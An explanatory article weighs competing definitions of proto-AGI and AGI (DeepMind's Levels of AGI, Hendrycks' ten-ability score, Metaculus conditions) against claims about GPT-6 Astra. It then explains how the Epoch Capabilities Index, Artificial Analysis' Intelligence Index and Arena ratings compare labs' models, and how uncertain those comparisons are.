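# Which AI laboratory is ahead, and whether Google DeepMind or another would build the first proto-AGI

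## What would count as the first proto-AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, rather than only at one, such as playing chess or recognising faces. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Several companies now say they are building such a system. "Proto-AGI" is a looser term for a system general enough to be an early or incomplete form of AGI. Depending on the definition, the first proto-AGI appeared in 2022, appeared in September 2026, or does not exist yet, and the company credited with building it also varies.

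The systems in question, called models, are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question or a picture of a computer screen, into an output, such as text, program code or a mouse click. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output. Compute is the processing power this takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Some companies publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model ("open weights"), while others keep them private and sell access.

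A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of the day. Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet's Google, makes the Gemini models. According to Semafor, it worked autonomously within Google for years before competition in AI pushed it into a central product role. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026 to become Alphabet's chief scientist and the lab's chair, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for its open-weight Llama models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which release many of their models with open weights.

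### A word without a test

There is no agreed test for proto-AGI. People tend to use the term when a system's breadth surprises them. The clearest early case was DeepMind's Gato, which *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes as a single neural network trained on 604 distinct tasks. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari video games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Its output could be a word, a button press or a torque on a robot's joint, depending on the context. Some commentators called it an early form of AGI at the time. If breadth alone is enough, DeepMind built the first proto-AGI in 2022.

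Few people now use the word that way. In StationLM's and Summify's summaries of podcast interviews with Hassabis, "proto-AGI" is something DeepMind is still working towards, a merger of its separate models for simulating worlds, acting inside them and generating images. The day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the education writer Stefan Bauschard called it "Proto-AGI". In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) credited the model with a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but saw no proof of human-level ability across the full range of real life.

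AGI at least has written definitions, so one way to define proto-AGI is by how much of a given AGI definition a system meets. Some definitions require only that a system be as capable as a person at most tasks. A much stricter one, included in a collection of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires an AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Four definitions are specific enough to test on real models.

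### Google DeepMind's two yardsticks

DeepMind's researchers wrote two of the four. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper proposing "Levels of AGI", grade systems on two axes. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance is how well it does them compared with people:

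- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the one it reaches on *most* tasks. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. In September 2023, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 were already competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". They marked "Competent AGI" as not yet achieved, and kept that entry when they revised the paper in September 2025. They think "Competent AGI"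 is the level that best fits most earlier ideas of AGI.

"Emerging AGI", as Morris and colleagues define it, is probably the closest thing in the literature to a formal definition of proto-AGI. By that definition, OpenAI was first among the systems they list as examples, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before Bard and Llama 2. Gato is not on the list. It had breadth, but Morris and colleagues also require reliable performance.

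The best models of December 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, very plausibly beat the median skilled adult at a large share of writing, programming and mathematics. It is unclear whether any of them is a Competent AGI, because the definition requires this of "most" tasks and Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count. They also offer no benchmark and do not set the share a system must pass, though they guess it will be very high and probably below 100%. They do say that a system can be ruled out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is only a prediction, but a list of such failures would be the right kind of evidence. In May 2026 Hassabis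 still described AGI as up to four years away, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026).

It is also awkward that the lab that wrote the levels is competing to build the first proto-AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to judge claims about AGI, credits the levels with treating generality explicitly. But it also points out that no set procedure governs changes to the levels or to the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain linked to that lab.

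DeepMind's second yardstick, from March 2026, deals with part of the measurement problem. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once. The procedure has three stages:

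1. Testers run the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed. The ten percentages together are its cognitive profile.

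This is easier to meet than the 2023 levels in one way, because the comparison group is now adults who finished school. A model could outscore most of them at programming and still fall short of the median programmer. It is harder in another way, because strength in nine faculties does not make up for weakness in the tenth. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They don't say what profile would count as AGI, and they think even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

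Burnell and colleagues give profiles only for hypothetical systems, not real models, because they consider existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing tests. As far as is publicly known, no lab, including DeepMind, has a full profile yet.

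### Definitions with a pass mark

The other two definitions do set a threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of intelligence testing. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% is AGI. Each 10% is divided among smaller tests. General knowledge, for example, is split into common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each.

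| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage matter most. This item covers learning from recent experience and retaining it, as a new employee does all day. Examples include remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's correction in later sessions without a reminder.

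*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten ability scores, because an average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and no memory storage would score 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give the same system zero. The choice doesn't affect full AGI, since 100% requires full marks in every ability under either method. It makes a large difference to proto-AGI, because how close a system with uneven abilities is to AGI depends on how its scores are combined.

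The table also doesn't show which lab is ahead, because both models in it are OpenAI's. It is out of date too, and the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Today's models would surely score higher than 57%, but a full score looks doubtful. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a favorable assessment of Astra by the market research firm Forrester, concedes that the model lost what it learned during a test when the run ended, so the same gap in memory storage remained a year later.

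The fourth definition comes from a forecasting website, where users have been predicting since January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. In its original form, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
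- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense through ambiguous sentences
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

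This was meant as a fairly low bar, and models have met most of the conditions. In February 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026): the Winograd challenge by GPT-3, the SAT by GPT-4 and the Turing test by GPT-4.5. All three models are OpenAI's, but a single model has to meet every condition, although it would be odd if a 2026 model could not do what its predecessors did. The SAT condition is harder to confirm than it looks, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data.

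The remaining condition is the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's account of trying an OpenAI agent, describes the question as settled in spirit since 2020 and open only because of this game. The condition still seems to be unmet in December 2026, perhaps because no lab has much reason to try. Forecasters did not treat it as trivial. In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), as the question is now titled, the median date was May 2027.

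### The claim for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he did not return to that test in September (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Neither man gave a definition or a threshold in these announcements (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Both also had money at stake, since Nvidia supplies the chips on which OpenAI trains.

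OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and its contract with Microsoft once attached consequences to declaring that AGI had been achieved. Morris and colleagues place that threshold at their Exceptional level, two steps above Competent. Anthropic has a similarly high target, "powerful AI", which would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, according to the wording quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Nobody has shown that Astra meets either standard.

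The best evidence in Astra's favour is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the group behind the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves). That harness lets a model carry over only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. This is evidence of quick learning, which critics had long said AI lacked. But the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

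Forrester did make the claim, and called Astra "competent AGI". Morris and colleagues use the same phrase for their second level, but Forrester's standard is much lower. Forrester asks for a system that works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, while Morris and colleagues ask for one that matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. The critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage set a far more demanding standard in a ten-point list that includes an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the well-educated-adult standard tangible, yet hardly any well-educated adult could write such a screenplay. Forrester's complaint that such items describe superintelligence seems fair.

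The table below puts the different standards side by side.

| Standard | First system to meet it | Lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network, hundreds of varied tasks | Gato, 2022 | Google DeepMind |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | ChatGPT, 2022 | OpenAI |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | None known; three of four conditions met | Open |
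| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Arguable; no agreed test | Open |
| Above the human median in all ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | No full profile published | Open |
| 100% on the ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | None; highest published score 57% | Open |

DeepMind was first by the loosest standard, and OpenAI was first by the next two. No lab has yet met a stricter one. People who ask whether DeepMind will be first usually have in mind something like Competent AGI, a system with no glaring gaps and at least ordinary human skill in nearly every area.

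### Built, released or recognised

Even with a definition, "first" can refer to three events. A lab can be the first to build a qualifying system, the first to release one, or the first whose system other people accept as qualifying. Astra shows how much time can separate these events. OpenAI was briefing officials in Washington about the model around the end of July 2026. It slowed the release to add safety testing, because the model's hacking ability might have reached the company's "critical" threshold. On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access, and paying ChatGPT users were due to follow within days. Astra has not yet been recognised as qualifying, and that may happen late, if at all. Brockman expected people to settle the date by looking back in a couple of years.

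The definitions differ on which event counts. Morris and colleagues hold that demonstrating the ability is enough and that deployment should not be part of the definition, so a lab could be first without releasing its system. A standard based on economic work favours counting the release, since a model kept inside the lab replaces nobody's labour. The Metaculus question uses the date when someone first publicly describes the system and its abilities, even if the judges accept it only later. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

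Outsiders can see when a lab releases a model and follow the argument over whether to recognize it as proto-AGI, but they learn when the lab built it only if the lab tells them. A rival testing an equally strong model that July could have finished it before OpenAI finished Astra, and the release dates would not show this.

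## How can models from different labs be put on one scale?

Release dates alone don't show which of two models is stronger, so measuring how far one lab is ahead of another, such as three months, requires putting both labs' models on the same scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives each model a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates a different score, its Intelligence Index. The ECI can separate labs that are a year apart, but its errors are about as large as the gaps between the leading labs.

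### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can distinguish two models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives an example of each problem. OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so the best models bunch together near the top score. On some benchmarks that top score is below 100% because the answer key contains errors.

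Testers also run different models on different benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs. Averaging the available scores would favour a model tested only on easy benchmarks.

### The formula behind the ECI

The way out comes from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. The method is called item response theory. Ho and colleagues use a simple version of it, with one equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

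score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of the model. This is the number that everyone wants.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, in the same units as capability.
- α_b is the slope of the benchmark, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

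If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the part in brackets is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, an older set of puzzles from the series that includes ARC-AGI-3. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

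| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar strength more sharply, but it saturates sooner.

An invented example shows how the equation links models that never took the same test. Model A scored 73% on benchmark X, model B scored 50% on benchmark Y, and neither took the other benchmark. Model C took both and scored 50% on X and 27% on Y. If both slopes are 1, C's capability equals the difficulty of X and is one unit below the difficulty of Y, because σ(−1) is 0.27. Y is therefore one unit harder than X. A's capability is one unit above the difficulty of X, because σ(1) is 0.73, and B's equals the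 difficulty of Y, so A and B are equally capable despite A's higher score.

Real data contain many such links, and they are slightly inconsistent, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The 255 unknowns are 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It calculates the scores that the equation predicts, subtracts the real ones, squares the errors and adds them up. Then it adjusts the unknowns slightly in the direction that reduces the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. This method is least squares, the usual way of fitting a line to scattered points. Ho and colleagues added a small penalty that discourages extreme values. A fit usually takes a few seconds.

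Some of the 1,324 scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used a consistent setup. The rest came from outside sources, where the setup often differed from model to model. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would have too few links to the others. Although the equation doesn't use release dates, compute or which lab built the model, the estimated capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, which is some reason to think the estimates measure something real.

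However, the scores alone do not determine the scale, because the equation depends only on α_b(C_m − D_b). Adding 7 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore anchored the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. This fixes the scale's zero and the size of its unit, as in defining a temperature scale.

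For the published ECI, Epoch uses different anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index drew on 41 benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful.

### Turning points into months

On the paper's scale GPT-5 scores 2.65 and o3 scores 2.51. The best score had been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap in time is:

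(2.65 − 2.51) / 0.55 ≈ 0.25 years, or about three months

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, 3.7 months later, so the converted estimate of three months is close to the actual gap. Ho and colleagues give the rate a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which puts the estimate between 2.5 and 3.7 months. They applied the same reasoning to the labs. Their top ten models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months of progress.

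Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on the published index, the ECI, had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, a five-point lead equals about 4.3 months (5 / 14 × 12). The paper's scale gives a similar rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in the paper, so the paper's 0.55 units a year corresponds to about 13 ECI points.

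The lead in months depends heavily on the period used to calculate the rate. Among models without reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same five points would be a ten-month lead. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the speed-up to April 2024, when growth in the best score rose by 90%. A lab's lead can therefore stay the same in points but halve in months because scores are rising faster.

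A lag in months can also be counted by the calendar, from the day the leader first reached the follower's current score, and this can give quite a different number. Epoch AI reported that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months, but four months makes sense as a calendar lag. The two counts can differ because the best score rises in jumps. Suppose a lab beat the record a month ago with a model 8 points above the old one. A rival that only just passes the old record today is one month behind by the calendar and nearly seven by points.

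The methods roughly agree on how far behind Google was in the September table. Google's highest-scoring model there was Gemini 3.7 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper line, released on 13 August 2026. It scored 157.1 points, 5.4 fewer than the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and that gap converts to 4.6 months. The calendar lag was 5.3 months, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed the same score on 5 March. All three companies have released stronger models since.

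It is less clear what a five-point lead means for a model's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If that relation still held, a lab five points ahead would have a model that could handle tasks about twice as long as its rival's could, but Epoch makes the claim only for the time of the launch.

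### How noisy the scores are

In the September 2026 table, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48, with a 90% interval from 159.33 to 165.76. Epoch estimated this uncertainty by refitting the index 500 times on resampled data and measuring how far the results spread. The interval is 6.4 points wide, or about 5.5 months of progress, which is larger than most of the leads that people argue about.

The scores also change between editions of the table, sometimes enough to reorder the models. The table below follows two close pairs through three editions. The first edition, from Epoch AI, covers leading models up to December 2025. The second, from August 2026, accompanied Epoch AI's analysis of how long models stay on top. The third is the September table.

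| Edition | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models to December 2025 | – | – | 153.99 | 152.03 |
| August 2026 | 161.29 | 161.00 | 153.43 | 153.75 |
| September 2026 | 161.71 | 162.48 | 153.06 | 153.31 |

GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead of Fable 5 by 0.29 points in August, or about a week of progress, and behind it by 0.77 points in September, or about three weeks. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed more. Gemini 3 Pro went from almost two points ahead to slightly behind, a swing of nearly two months, even though its performance had not gotten worse in the meantime.

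This happens because the computer fits all the models and benchmarks together. If a new model does worse on a benchmark than its other results suggest, the fit can partly account for this by treating that benchmark as harder. Every older model that did well on it then rises a little on the scale, although its benchmark scores haven't changed. New results for GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet can shift the whole table, since those two define the scale. The top of the table is probably the least stable part because it depends on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models have done well on these so far, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimated how hard these benchmarks are.

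Two models with overlapping uncertainty intervals are not necessarily tied. Suppose each model's score has an uncertainty of plus or minus 3 points, and the errors are independent. The intervals overlap until the scores are 6 points apart, but the uncertainty of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A gap of 5 points would therefore be decent evidence of a lead, even though the intervals overlap.

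The errors in an index like this one are not independent either. If a benchmark on which both models did well turns out to be easier than the fit had assumed, both models drop and the gap between them hardly changes. The general rule is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two errors move together. The more they do, the more certain the difference becomes. If the errors in the September figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro follow a bell curve, the probability that Fable 5 was really ahead is about 61% when the errors are independent and about 82% when their correlation is 0.9. Both calculations use the same two intervals.

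The August table suggests that shared errors were large. It gave GPT-5 an interval of 147.33 to 156.34, although Epoch fixes that model's score at 150. The August intervals probably included uncertainty about the scale itself, and an error in the scale would raise or lower many models' scores together. In the September table, GPT-5 had no interval, and the interval for Fable 5 had shrunk from 11.1 points to 6.4.

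The proper way to compare two models is to calculate the gap between them in every refit and count how often it is positive. Epoch has since made this easier by moving the index to a Bayesian model. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry published a report on the change on 4 November 2026, and one of its aims was to let Epoch compare models directly, according to the summary on Epoch AI's staff page *Alexander Barry*. The equation is the same, but Epoch no longer fits it by least squares. Instead, it draws thousands of plausible combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A model's ECI is its average over all the draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Because each draw includes a value for every model, the share of draws in which A beats B directly estimates the probability that A is ahead.

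The new version also treats some scores as more reliable than others. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, and the expected error of a score is 2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the score the equation predicts. With a noise level of 0.1, the expected error is 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range in which a benchmark is informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every draw, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two. The August and September figures above predate the switch.

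### Whether one number is enough

All of this assumes that a model's ability is a single quantity. Ho and colleagues say that it isn't, and that they made the assumption for simplicity. To see how much error this caused, they compared predicted scores with real ones. On average, the equation accounted for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability number also predicted METR's time horizons well. When Ho and colleagues fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, the R² was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

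One number therefore captures most of the differences between models. The remaining errors, called residuals, follow a pattern by lab. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that mix text with other media.

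They also cite a 2025 analysis of nearly the same data by Greg Burnham of Epoch. Burnham used principal components analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which models differ most, then the next most important combination, and so on. Two combinations explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because models that score high on it are good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

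The mix of benchmarks therefore helps decide who leads. Claude models would tend to rise if Epoch added more coding tests, and Gemini models would tend to rise if it added more image tests. In the paper's method, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In one of its examples, a model with a general ECI of 155 performs on mathematics like a model with a general ECI of 160. That five-point difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in either table, so the choice of tests could easily reverse the order of two labs that close.

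Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, and two of the five authors, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, worked there. Epoch discloses this and, in its *Acknowledgements*, describes the ECI as an independent product to which it holds full rights. There is little sign that the index favors Google. The equation treats every lab alike, the code is public, and Google built only two of the 13 reasoning models that had set a record by September 2026. Any bias would most likely come from the choice of benchmarks, which Epoch makes.

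Developers can distort the result in more obvious ways, by reporting only their best scores or by training with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the first problem but do little about the second, since a model tuned for a benchmark will do well on it whoever runs the test. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

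### The Artificial Analysis index

The Intelligence Index avoids most of the statistics by taking a weighted average of a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, in four categories weighted at 25% each: knowledge work, coding, science and general.

The AI educator Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Their average is 26.0, which matches the official total. The category scores do not always average to the total, because one of the tests, AA-Briefcase, uses Elo, a rating system from chess that ranks players by their results against each other. Elo ratings change as new players join, so Artificial Analysis freezes the value that goes into the total.

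In November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 and the cheaper Muse Ember at 36. The first score is from its page for Claude Fable 5.2, and the other two are from its article on Muse Ember.

All the models take the same tests, which is an advantage over the ECI because nobody has to infer how they would have done on missing ones. But the weights are a matter of judgement. If knowledge work counted for 40% and the other three categories for 20% each, Mistral Large 4 would score 29.0 points instead of 26.0.

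A fixed set of tests also saturates, and Artificial Analysis has to keep replacing it. The weights of version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, show how much the index changed within half a year:

| Test in version 4.1 (June 2026) | Weight | In version 5.0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work) | 20% | Gone |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 16% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
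| τ³-Bench Banking (customer service) | 14% | Gone |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12% | HLE-Diamond |
| AA-Omniscience (facts, and not guessing) | 12% | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 8% | Gone |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6% | Gone |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 6% | Gone |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 6% | CritPt v2, hard subset |

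The other five tests in version 5.0.1 are AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, GDP.pdf, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Because the tests change so much between versions, scores from different versions cannot be compared. Even a small update can change scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers, and scores rose slightly across the board. Claude Opus 5 led that version with 63, but this does not show that it is nearly as good as a model that scores 65 on a later version. For the same reason, there is no long trend line for converting a gap in scores into months, as there is for the ECI.

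The two indices can disagree about how close a race is. On 10 June 2026, the day after its release, Claude Fable 5 was nearly 5 points ahead of any other lab's best model on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. On the ECI, it was within one point of GPT-5.5 Pro in both the August and September tables, and behind it in August. The indices use different point scales, but one showed a clear lead and the other a near tie. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Fable 5 was far ahead on GDPval-AA, with a rating of 1818 against 1531 for GPT-5.5, and that test had the most weight in the version of the Intelligence Index that Artificial Analysis introduced in June. The Intelligence Index also consists mainly of text tests in English. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, so the strength on image tasks that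 Ho and colleagues found in Gemini models adds little to their total scores.

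## Why do different tests name different leaders?

In September 2026, three independent scoreboards gave different rankings for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, a comparison by the software vendor Improvado, reports that the two models tied at 53 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Fable 5.1 was narrowly first on the agent leaderboard of Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and Astra was ahead on the ECI. The rankings differ partly because the labs' models are good at different things. Much of the remaining difference comes from how testers run the models, and some of the gaps are too small to be meaningful.

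### Votes on Arena

On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. A computer then searches for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely, using this equation for the chance that model A beats model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with a second model in place of the benchmark. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, and a model 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time.

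Arena has separate leaderboards for different kinds of work. On the one for web development, Astra had 1797 points and Fable 5.1 had 1762, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The gap is 35 points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−35/400)) ≈ 0.55

Voters would therefore prefer Astra's work about 55 times in 100, a small advantage that takes many votes to detect. Even if two models were equally good, more than a third of 100-vote samples would split 55 to 45 or more unevenly.

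The main weakness of voting is that people reward what they like and what they can check. A hard proof with a subtle error may beat a correct one that is less pleasant to read. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, shows how much a model's appeal can differ from its ability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes Every, a company that tries out new models on its own work, as saying that nobody on its 30-person team loved the model. But several people who used it for difficult mathematics were delighted.

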